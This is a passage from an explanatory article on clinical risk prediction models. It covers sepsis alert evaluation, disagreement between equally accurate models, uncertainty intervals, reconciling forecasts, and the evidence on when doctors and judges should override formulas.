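The first method gave each hospitalization one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

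The second method checked every patient each hour, starting two hours after admission. It tested how well the highest score from the previous two hours predicted the onset of sepsis within the next eight. The average AUROC was only 0.62, and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the positive predictive value can fall this much. Suppose a model flags 24 patients who develop sepsis and 144 who do not. Counted by patient, 24 of 168 flags are correct, or 14%. Now suppose each flagged patient is above the threshold at ten hourly checks, and for the patients who develop sepsis, four of those checks fall in the eight hours before onset. Counted by check, the same scores produce 96 correct flags out of 1,680, or 6%.

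The AUROC fell partly because the first method uses the outcome to decide which scores to count. If a patient's score is high on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, the method leaves out Monday's false alarm. Patients without sepsis also went home after a median of 4.7 hours, so their scores had little time to rise. The second method avoids both problems but excludes any sepsis that began in the first two hours after admission.

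Counting by patient can also understate a model's performance. In Kamran and colleagues' study of version 1, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high score, which may have made version 1 look worse than it was.

The count by patient matters more if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, and the count by prediction matters more if a nurse has to go to the bedside for every alert. The count by prediction can be too strict, though, because an alert ten hours before onset is "false" under an eight-hour limit, even if a doctor might find it useful. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within twelve hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one that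 began at any later point in the stay.

Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think muting after early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have come at the right time. The result may understate how well the alert works in practice, because a doctor who received the first alert may still be watching the patient.

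### How far local tuning helps

None of these studies compared tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so the benefit of tuning is uncertain. Measured per hospitalization, the untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 near Boston is in the middle of the range for the four tuned sites. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 of the hospital system's own encounters, and it had an AUROC of 0.89 on 198,494 later encounters.

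Tuning looks much more valuable when performance is measured by prediction, though some of the gap probably comes from the method, and the patients also differed. With an eight-hour limit, the AUROC was 0.84 for the tuned model at Mass General Brigham and 0.62 for the untuned model. The 0.62 is an average of separate hourly results, which compare patients only with others at the same point in their stay. That is a harder task if both scores and sepsis rates are high soon after arrival and then fall, as they did at the hospitals with the untuned model.

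Tuning can in principle repair more than the simple recalibration described for the heart scores, because it can change how much each input counts. But it cannot separate patients with sepsis from those without it when their records look alike. Even after tuning, version 2 did worst at the two academic hospitals with the most complex cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for version 1 across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, with worse performance where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One likely reason is that very sick patients often have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis.

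Tuning also fits the model to local habits. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a hospital's doctors tend to miss sepsis in some kind of patient, its records will list those patients as not having sepsis, and a model tuned on the records may learn to give such patients low scores.

### What the averages hide about one alert

About 68% of patients in the Mass General Brigham study went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, so giving them low scores could raise the model's overall AUROC. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A ward doctor who relies on the overall figure will expect too much of the alert.

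Age makes a large difference too. In the untuned model's test, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but also flagged 32% of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases and flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Alerts were therefore correct more often for the younger patients (23% against 14%), although that group had only 54 sepsis cases. The model missed a larger share of cases among the young, but sepsis was so much rarer in that group that only about 0.5% of those without an alert had it, compared with 3.5% of older patients without one.

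Whether an alert was correct can also depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores against three definitions. Of the 198,494 encounters, 5,832 had sepsis by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance, and 2,366 by the one used in American hospital quality reports. Sepsis-3 also does not count sepsis that doctors never treat, so an alert for a patient with untreated sepsis is recorded as a false alarm, even though it is the kind of alert that could have helped most.

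Epic gives one rule for disregarding a version 2 score, which is that the score is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this rule and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The 60% of cases caught at Michigan is therefore 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. The rule is crude, but staff can apply it before anyone knows the outcome. Once the blood count is available, the model scores every patient, however unusual, whereas COMPOSER, another sepsis model, can withhold a prediction.

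## How equally good models disagree about the same patient

Two hospitals can give the same patient different sepsis scores because each has tuned its own version of the formula. Models can also disagree when none of them has an obvious fault. Researchers can measure this disagreement without waiting for outcomes by running several models on the same patients and comparing the predictions.

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews studies that compare different models' predictions for the same patients. The clearest is *Outcome prediction for individual intensive care patients* (Lemeshow, Klar and Teres, 1995), which applied two models that predict death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average predictions differed by only 1 percentage point.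 But their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%.

The two models probably disagree partly because they use different information. APACHE II has 12 risk factors and MPM II has 13, but they share only three: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and the oxygen level in the blood. Each model therefore compares the patient with a different group of people, which is an example of the reference class problem. In some of the other studies Stern reviews, the models were not equally accurate, so they may have disagreed partly because one model was worse.

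Stern also gives a small example of models that are equally good by all the usual measures but disagree about individual patients. Three of six patients will have the outcome. A model sorts the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the outcome, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, because the model can miss any of the three patients with the outcome and wrongly flag any of the three without it. All nine have identical calibration and discrimination, yet no patient is in the same risk group in all nine.

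### Modelling choices and the statin threshold

APACHE II and MPM II came from different research teams. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) instead kept the data and statistical method the same and changed a few decisions that reasonable researchers might make differently. They used the records of 3.86 million patients in English primary care. Their model A has the same inputs as QRISK2, and each later model adds something to the one before. For women with a risk of 9% to 10% under model A, just below the threshold for offering a statin, the table shows the range that contains the middle 95% of their risks under each later model.

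| Model | What it adds | Range of risks |
|---|---|---|
| B | The extra inputs of QRISK3 | 8.0–13.5% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart, frequent consultations and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% |
| D | The calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| E | The region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| F | Individual estimates of missing measurements, in place of averages | 4.4–16.3% |

For men, the range under model F was 4.6% to 15.8%. Conventional 95% confidence intervals did not reflect this spread. For these women under model A, the interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average.

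Switching models moved many patients across the 10% treatment threshold. Among women with a risk of 9% to 10% under model A, 29% had a risk of at least 10% under model F. Among those with a risk of 10% to 11% under model A, 57% fell below 10% under model F. Yet the C-index for women was 0.86 for model A and 0.87 for all the others. The patients were between 25 and 84 years old, so age alone probably explains much of how well every model ranked them.

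Some of this spread is an improvement rather than an error. Model F uses more information, so it should separate women whom model A treats alike. But a doctor who has only model A cannot tell which of these women would get a risk of 5% from model F and which would get 16%.

The calendar year made the largest difference. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year, so a patient in 2016 would have a rate about a third lower than a patient with the same entries in 2006 (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Models A, B and C ignore this decline. Pate and colleagues estimated that 6.7 million people in England had a risk of 10% or more under model A in 2016, and that 3.8 million of them would be below 10% under model F. If the decline is real, leaving it out is a mistake and not just a different modelling choice. Another study suggests it is real, because it found that hospital admissions for heart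 attacks fell by about 5% a year between 2002 and 2010. Pate and colleagues still want someone to check whether changes in how doctors used the database contributed to the apparent decline.

A patient's estimated risk can even depend on which general practice they attend. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, adjusted QRISK3 for differences between 392 practices. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10% then had adjusted risks ranging from 7.2% to 13.7%, while the C-statistic rose only from 0.850 to 0.852. In simulations, chance explained little of this spread. Practices may differ in their patients' health and in their record-keeping. About 19% of patients had no recorded body mass index in some practices, compared with 60% in others.

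### Refitting a model on resampled data

Suppose researchers settle every modelling choice in advance. Their model will still depend on which patients happened to be in the data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, describe how to measure this with bootstrapping, which imitates the collection of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the old one. For a model built on 500 patients, the steps are:

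1. Draw 500 patients at random from the original 500, putting each one back after the draw. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Build a new model on this sample, repeating the whole original procedure, including any selection of inputs.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
4. Do all this at least 200 times. For each patient, the middle 95% of the predictions form an uncertainty interval.

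Refitting the heart-attack models gave someone with an original estimate of 20% predictions from about 0% to 80% when the sample had 500 patients, and from 15% to 25% when it had 40,830. The C-statistic would not have revealed the problem, because 95% of the models refitted on the 500-patient sample scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

Riley and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should provide such intervals for every prediction. Doctors can use them to judge whether a prediction is firm enough to act on. CRASH, a model for patients with head injuries, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 48% to 69%, so the risk is high at either end. A doctor would learn almost nothing from an interval of 8% to 89%, which might be a good reason to seek more information or not to use the model for that patient. Intervals can also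 reveal groups that the data cover poorly. In a model for people starting chemotherapy, predictions were less certain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

Some patients also want to know how reliable their estimate is. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant quoting a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. Others may find an interval confusing or frightening, and many people find even a single percentage hard to interpret. Riley and colleagues therefore do not recommend that doctors show intervals to every patient.

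Taking uncertainty into account can change the risk estimate itself. In one example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%, which reverses the decision. The reversal matters little, because a man so close to his threshold has little to gain or lose by choosing one option over the other.

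More seriously, refitting captures only part of the uncertainty. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients in Leuven, Belgium. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining measurements or filling gaps in them, and data from 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, then refitted each of the 594 combinations on 100 samples. The table shows how widely the middle 95% of predictions spread for an average patient.

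| Patients in each sample | Refitting one model | All 594 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

More data nearly removed the variation from refitting but hardly reduced the rest. Even with 10,000 patients per sample, 11% of the models on average disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold in diagnosing ovarian cancer.

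The 39 points probably overstate the disagreement between equally good models. The average AUROC was 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so some were clearly worse than others. But every model used the same six predictors, and varying those would have increased the spread. The samples in the table were synthetic, though the researchers based them on real patients.

### Uncertain risks and uncertain outcomes

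Statisticians call uncertainty about a patient's risk epistemic, because better knowledge could reduce it. Even when the risk is known, what will happen to the patient is still uncertain, and they call this uncertainty aleatoric.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have an estimated 24% risk of death. Very large studies show that 24% of people with Anna's recorded characteristics die. For people with Ben's, the evidence leaves it equally likely that the figure is 8% or 40%. Given what anyone knows today, both have a 24% chance of dying, so this uncertainty does not make Ben's outcome harder to predict than Anna's.

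Another study of the same characteristics would leave Anna's estimate at 24%, but it could move Ben's to 8% or 40% and change his treatment. A hospital with 100 patients like Anna would see about 24 deaths, give or take 4. With 100 patients like Ben, it would see either about 8 or about 40, so a plan based on 24 would be badly wrong either way.

### Correcting models where they disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two models cannot remain far apart for many people if their users have enough data and are willing to correct them. The users first choose a tolerance, say 5 percentage points, and count any larger difference between two predictions as a disagreement. They then split the people the models disagree about into two groups, according to which model's prediction is higher. In each group, the models' average predictions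 differ by more than 5 points, so at least one average must be more than 2.5 points from the true frequency. If the group is large, the users can tell from its outcomes which model is wrong.

The procedure measures accuracy by squared error, the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Shifting a model's predictions for a group so that their average matches the observed frequency lowers the squared error by

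share of people in the group × (observed frequency − average prediction)²

Here is one round with invented numbers. Models X and Y make predictions for 10,000 new people and disagree about 3,000 of them.

| | X higher (2,000 people) | Y higher (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of X | 16% | 6% |
| Average prediction of Y | 8% | 14% |
| Observed frequency | 9% | 11% |
| Gain from correcting X | 0.2 × 0.07² = 0.00098 | 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025 |
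| Gain from correcting Y | 0.2 × 0.01² = 0.00002 | 0.1 × 0.03² = 0.00009 |

The largest gain comes from correcting X where it is higher. X predicted 320 events among these 2,000 people, give or take about 16, and only 180 occurred, so luck cannot explain the gap. Y predicted 160, give or take 12, and luck could explain that gap. The procedure therefore subtracts 7 points from each of X's predictions for this group (assuming all were above 7%). Someone with predictions of 16% and 8% now has 9% and 8%, which counts as agreement. Someone with 30% and 10% now has 23% and 10%, and goes into the next round with everyone else the models still disagree about.

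Each correction lowers one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. They stop only when the share of people the models disagree about falls below a threshold chosen in advance. Nobody has to decide beforehand which model is better, and both may need correcting.

The data must be new to both models. Roth and colleagues point out that the amount needed does not depend on how complicated the models are. But by their formula, a 95% guarantee that two models will end up within 5 points of each other for 90% of people requires hundreds of millions of records. The formula allows for the worst case, and a single round can be convincing with a few thousand people, as in the example.

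Despite this result, studies have found equally good models that disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that such disagreements persist because researchers usually choose the best model of one type, such as a regression formula. A corrected model is the original formula plus a list of adjustments, and it doesn't have to belong to that type.

### Errors that agreement can hide

The procedure guarantees that the models agree, but they may agree on the wrong answer. Stern's six patients can illustrate this if each now stands for a type with 1,000 people. Everyone of types 4, 5 and 6 has the outcome, and nobody else does. One model gives types 1, 4 and 5 a risk of 67% and the rest 33%. Another gives types 2, 4 and 6 a risk of 67% and the rest 33%.

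The models disagree about types 1 and 5 and about types 2 and 6. In each pair, 50% of people have the outcome. Both models are wrong when checked against the data, and the corrections bring all four types to 50% in both. The models now agree about everyone, so the procedure stops. But both still give type 4 a risk of 67%, although everyone of that type has the outcome, and type 3 a risk of 33%, although nobody of that type does. A simple calibration check would catch these errors, which comparing the models with each other misses.

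Real models share errors as well. Pate and colleagues' models A, B and C all leave out the decline in cardiovascular disease, so agreement among them about a patient in 2016 would be little reassurance. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 prediction techniques on English patients. Some treated people who left the study early as if they had stayed healthy, and these models substantially underestimated risk. This probably helps explain why a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% for patients whose risk was about 10% under QRISK3. A researcher who compared only models with this fault could have mistaken their agreement for evidence that the low predictions were accurate.

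New data from the source population will not reveal an error that appears only in the target population. Reconciled models can also disagree about a different share of people in the target population. Roth and colleagues note that if the sample does not represent the population, models that agree about 99% of the sample may disagree about a much larger share of people outside it.

Disagreement is still a useful warning sign, partly because a doctor can see it before the outcome is known. It shows that a patient's prediction depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently, and some statistical methods turn it into a formal unreliability score. Roth and colleagues suggest that when only a few people remain in dispute, an institution could realistically send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. This is unnecessary when all the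 models support the same decision, as when the predictions for a patient run from 30% to 100% and treatment starts at 10%.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a prediction is safe to use. None of Pate and colleagues' six models has an input for familial hypercholesterolaemia. If the 58-year-old man had this disorder, all six might predict a risk close to 11%, which would probably be too low.

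## When people overrule a formula

A doctor who knows that the 58-year-old man has familial hypercholesterolaemia should disregard the 11%, even if six models agree on it. The American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed such cases in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick to the 84%.

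Grove and Meehl (1996) argue in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that broken legs matter even though each kind is rare. A wrong guess matters to the person concerned, and there may be so many different decisive facts that together they affect a sizeable group. A formula cannot list them all, since ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups.

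Meehl still expected experts to see far more exceptions than there are. The broken leg is a safe exception because anybody can check that the professor is in a cast, and everybody knows that a hip cast would keep him from going out. Familial hypercholesterolaemia is nearly as safe, because doctors can test for it and know that it causes early heart disease. A parole board's exception for a prisoner who seems to have changed is much less safe. The board may have misread him, and even a sincere change of heart may have little bearing on whether he will reoffend.

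### Experts against formulas

Meehl also had evidence that experts' departures from formulas tend to be mistakes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, collected studies that compared human judgement with fixed procedures for predicting health or behaviour, ranging from a single cut-off to elaborate statistical models. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the results, 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal, and 8 favoured the experts. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, and experienced experts did no better against the formula than inexperienced ones.

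A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht (2025) cites in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, had a similar result. Of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistics, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the experts. Neither review shows that formulas always do better, but a formula that only matches the experts is usually cheaper than using them.

The formulas that outperformed people were often crude. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. The correlation between these ratings and parolees' behaviour over the next year was at most 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with three inputs (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached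 0.22. The formula still predicted poorly, but it did better than the interviewers, who had the same three facts.

### Did the experts have their usual information?

Critics of these comparisons say that experts did not get to use what they normally know. Meehl's ground rules required both sides to have the same data. Recht argues that this makes the result true almost by definition, and calls it "a rigged game". Suppose 100 professors have identical entries in the cinema formula, and 84 of them go. Nobody who knows only those entries can reliably get more predictions right than the 84 they would get by answering "yes" for everyone. To do better, an expert needs another fact, such as the cast on a professor's leg, and the ground rules would require that the formula get it too.

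The argument is correct about the best possible rule, but nobody knows that rule until the outcomes are known. A real formula is built on older cases and could easily do worse than a good expert, so the 64 studies that favoured formulas are still informative. Most of the 136 studies also broke the ground rule in the experts' favour by giving them everything the formula had plus more information, and none gave the formula more than the experts.

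Reading more information about a patient is still different from meeting them. In K. L. Lee and colleagues' 1986 comparison on heart disease, the doctors worked from a one-page summary. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have predicted better than formulas in some comparisons where they saw the patients. In one, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients and reviewed their tests predicted outcomes better than APACHE II. The next version, APACHE III, did better than such judgements at predicting who would leave hospital alive. Dawes and colleagues conclude that experts should improve the formula by adding whatever they notice as a new input. This works for common signs, but few hospitals will ever have enough data on the rarest ones.

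Grove and Meehl also consider the objection that a formula from elsewhere may not suit a clinic's own patients. They reply that if a formula beats clinicians by 20% in several places, it could lose 10% in a new one and still be ahead. Clinicians who trained elsewhere have the same problem, since their experience also comes from other patients. This is a fair answer for the heart scores, which kept most of their ability to rank patients, but a much weaker one for the schizophrenia models that Chekroud and colleagues tested, which were no better than chance in new trials.

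### What the comparisons imply about overrides

Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to apply these comparisons to broken-leg cases. Where an expert and a formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. An expert who was right in most disagreements would therefore beat the formula overall, but experts seldom do so in the studies.

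Suppose a formula is right in 60 cases out of 100 and an expert in 50, and they disagree about 30. The formula must be right in 20 of the 30 and the expert in 10. Grove and Meehl point out that many disagreements arise because people weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, not because of special facts. But some of the expert's 10 successes may be real broken legs. If 5 of them were, someone who followed the expert in those 5 cases and the formula in the rest would be right 65 times, more often than either the formula or the expert alone. So the comparisons are good evidence against letting experts replace formulas, but they don't show whether a few well-chosen overrides would help. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this. They suggested that experts should override a formula only occasionally, when the case is very clear.

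In a few experiments, people were shown a rule and were free to depart from it. In one that Dawes and colleagues describe, people picked the winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and people who knew a lot did even worse, apparently because they used the rule less.

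Dawes also tested colleagues who selected graduate students at the University of Oregon. The department had decided to reject everyone below a certain combination of grades and test scores without further review. Dawes secretly forwarded the application of anyone below the line who seemed to have some special strength. None of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was an applicant above the line with a comparable strength. The test shows how easily a strength can look like grounds for an exception when one considers a single file, though whether it justifies an exception depends on how common it is among people with better scores. The test cannot show how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

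### The arithmetic of false exceptions

Suppose a rule decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases. It gets all 50 exceptions wrong and 80% of the other 950 cases right, so 760 decisions are correct. A judge then reviews every case and reverses the rule in 40 of the 50 exceptions, but also in 10% of the ordinary cases, or 95. If the rule is as accurate in those 95 as in the other ordinary cases, the judge spoils 76 correct decisions and corrects 19 wrong ones by luck, a net loss of 57. The judge ends up with 760 + 40 − 57 = 743 correct decisions, 17 fewer than the rule alone, despite recognizing four out of five exceptions.

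Let *e* be the share of cases that are exceptions, *h* the share of exceptions the judge spots, *f* the share of ordinary cases the judge wrongly treats as exceptions, and *a* the rule's accuracy in ordinary cases. Overriding increases the number of correct decisions if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (2*a* − 1)

The last term is the average loss from reversing an ordinary case, since a share *a* of those decisions were right and the rest were wrong. In the example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.057. The judge would break even by reversing about 7% of ordinary cases. If only 10 cases in 1,000 were exceptions, the break-even rate would be about 1.3%, even if the judge were just as good at spotting them.

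The table compares this judge with two more cautious ones.

| Decisions the judge reverses | Exceptions decided correctly | Ordinary cases decided correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 760 | 760 |
| 40 exceptions, 95 ordinary cases | 40 | 703 | 743 |
| 40 exceptions, 50 ordinary cases | 40 | 730 | 770 |
| 20 exceptions, 10 ordinary cases | 20 | 754 | 774 |

The judge in the last row misses most of the exceptions but has the best total, so Grove and Meehl's advice to override the formula only in very clear cases makes sense.

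Overriding is worthwhile if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the original example, 59 of the judge's 135 reversals were correct, or 44%. This assumes that every mistake is equally bad. If a mistake about an exception did twice as much harm as any other, the 40 exceptions would count as 80 and outweigh the net loss of 57, so the first judge would be right to go on overriding. A doctor who fears missing a fatal disorder can reasonably accept many false exceptions, as long as the extra tests or treatment do little harm.

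### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

Many American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial, but let the judges overrule it. In New York City, the official assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges followed this recommendation about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. These figures don't show whether the judges were right, but judges who reject most of a tool's recommendations in violent cases cannot mainly be picking out rare exceptions. They may tolerate less risk than the tool's designers did.

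It is hard to find out whether such overrides help. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. A judge who releases very few people will also see little misconduct without being any good at prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed both problems by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where chance largely determined which judge got which case. Lenient judges released defendants of a kind that strict judges detained, and how those defendants behaved after release helped the researchers estimate what the detained ones would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

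On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate, the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. These results depend on estimates of what detained people would have done if released, but several estimation methods gave similar results.

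Other courts have had different results, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of algorithms in criminal justice. In the first randomized field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges received recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. They followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but error rates did not differ significantly between cases with and without them. The trial tested the effect of giving judges advice, so it cannot show whether they were right to override the other 30%. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions judges made without them, and found that the tool made more mistakes and recommended cash bail too often.

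The two findings are compatible, because overriding a weak rule does less harm than overriding a strong one. In the formula above, if the rule is right in only 60% of ordinary cases instead of 80%, each unnecessary reversal does a third as much harm on average. Pretrial tools are fairly weak; Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six in which the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. So a result from one city's tool is weak evidence about whether judges elsewhere should defer to a different one.

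### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each judge using only the recorded information. Unrecorded facts are helping a judge who outperforms the imitation and adding noise for one who does worse. The better judges outperformed their imitations, while the others did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from an earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to copy judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

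The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating factors in the case, which predict more. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. The study covered only 62 judges, about six of them in the better group, so these contrasts are suggestive at most.

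Some overrides have little to do with the defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Doctors and other professionals

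The evidence on doctors is less direct. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. However, a doctor may know something about a patient that no researcher can find in the records. The evidence on hiring managers is clearer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that those who most often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees.

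Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors and their relatives may know when a guideline does not apply to them. But doctors can also be overconfident about their own families, and lower adherence does not show that departing from the guidelines helped.

When doctors use AI to interpret a scan, its prediction is based on the same image they see. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not, on average, make a correct decision more likely unless the radiologists also had contextual information. This average combines cases where radiologists caught the algorithm's mistakes with cases where they rejected its correct predictions. One would have to count these separately to tell whether radiologists can recognize exceptions.

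## Statistical methods that flag unsuitable patients

When a judge or a doctor overrides a formula, it is hard to tell whether they have noticed a real exception or an irrelevant detail. Statisticians have developed methods that check each new patient and flag predictions that are likely to be wrong. These methods follow a fixed rule, so researchers can test on past patients whether the flagged predictions were less accurate than the others.

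### Comparing a score with a second model

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, introduced an "unreliability score" and tested it on GRACE. GRACE estimates the risk of death within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, which is a heart attack or a similar sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Refitting GRACE many times would require the original patient records, which hospitals rarely share. The unreliability score needs only summary statistics:

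1. Split the patients behind GRACE into those who died and those who survived. For each group, record the average of every input and how the inputs vary together.
2. Generate a million artificial patients from each summary, assuming bell-shaped distributions, and calculate a GRACE prediction for each of them.
3. For a real patient, look up how common their GRACE prediction is among the artificial patients who died and among those who survived.
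4. Combine these two figures with the overall death rate, using Bayes' rule, to get a second estimate of the patient's risk.
5. The unreliability score, *U*, is the gap between the two estimates.

Suppose 7% of all patients die and GRACE predicts a 20% risk of death for one patient. Predictions close to 20% occur in 3% of the artificial patients who died and 0.4% of those who survived. The patient's odds of death are then (0.07 / 0.93) × (3 / 0.4) ≈ 0.56, which is a probability of 36%, so *U* is 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16.

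The researchers had records of 43,063 patients from an international registry and used 13,777 to build the second model and the rest to test it. The 1% of patients with the most unreliable predictions had a *U* above 0.11. They tended to be older and to have more cardiac risk factors. GRACE underestimated their risk of death and ranked them much less accurately than the other 99%. Collin Stultz, the senior researcher, compares GRACE's predictions for these patients to "flipping a coin" in MIT News' *Technique reveals whether models of patient risk are accurate*.

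The coin comparison probably makes GRACE look worse than it is. In the formula for *U*, the second estimate depends on the patient only through the GRACE prediction, so patients with the same prediction always get the same *U*. The most unreliable 1% therefore probably have a narrow range of predictions, and any score is less able to rank people when it gives them similar risks. The underestimated deaths are better evidence of a fault. But a fault that affects everyone with a certain prediction is a calibration error, which local data could correct, and it does not show that any particular patient is unusual.

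A second test, of a model that predicts stroke in hospital, gave weaker results. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients had a stroke. For the 1% of patients with the least reliable predictions, the model underestimated risk and was worse at ranking patients by risk, but the higher average error in this group could have been due to chance.

Myers and colleagues recommend gathering more information about any patient with a *U* above 0.11 on GRACE. They caution that a low *U* does not make a prediction reliable, because both estimates come from the same patients and inputs.

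### Distance to earlier patients

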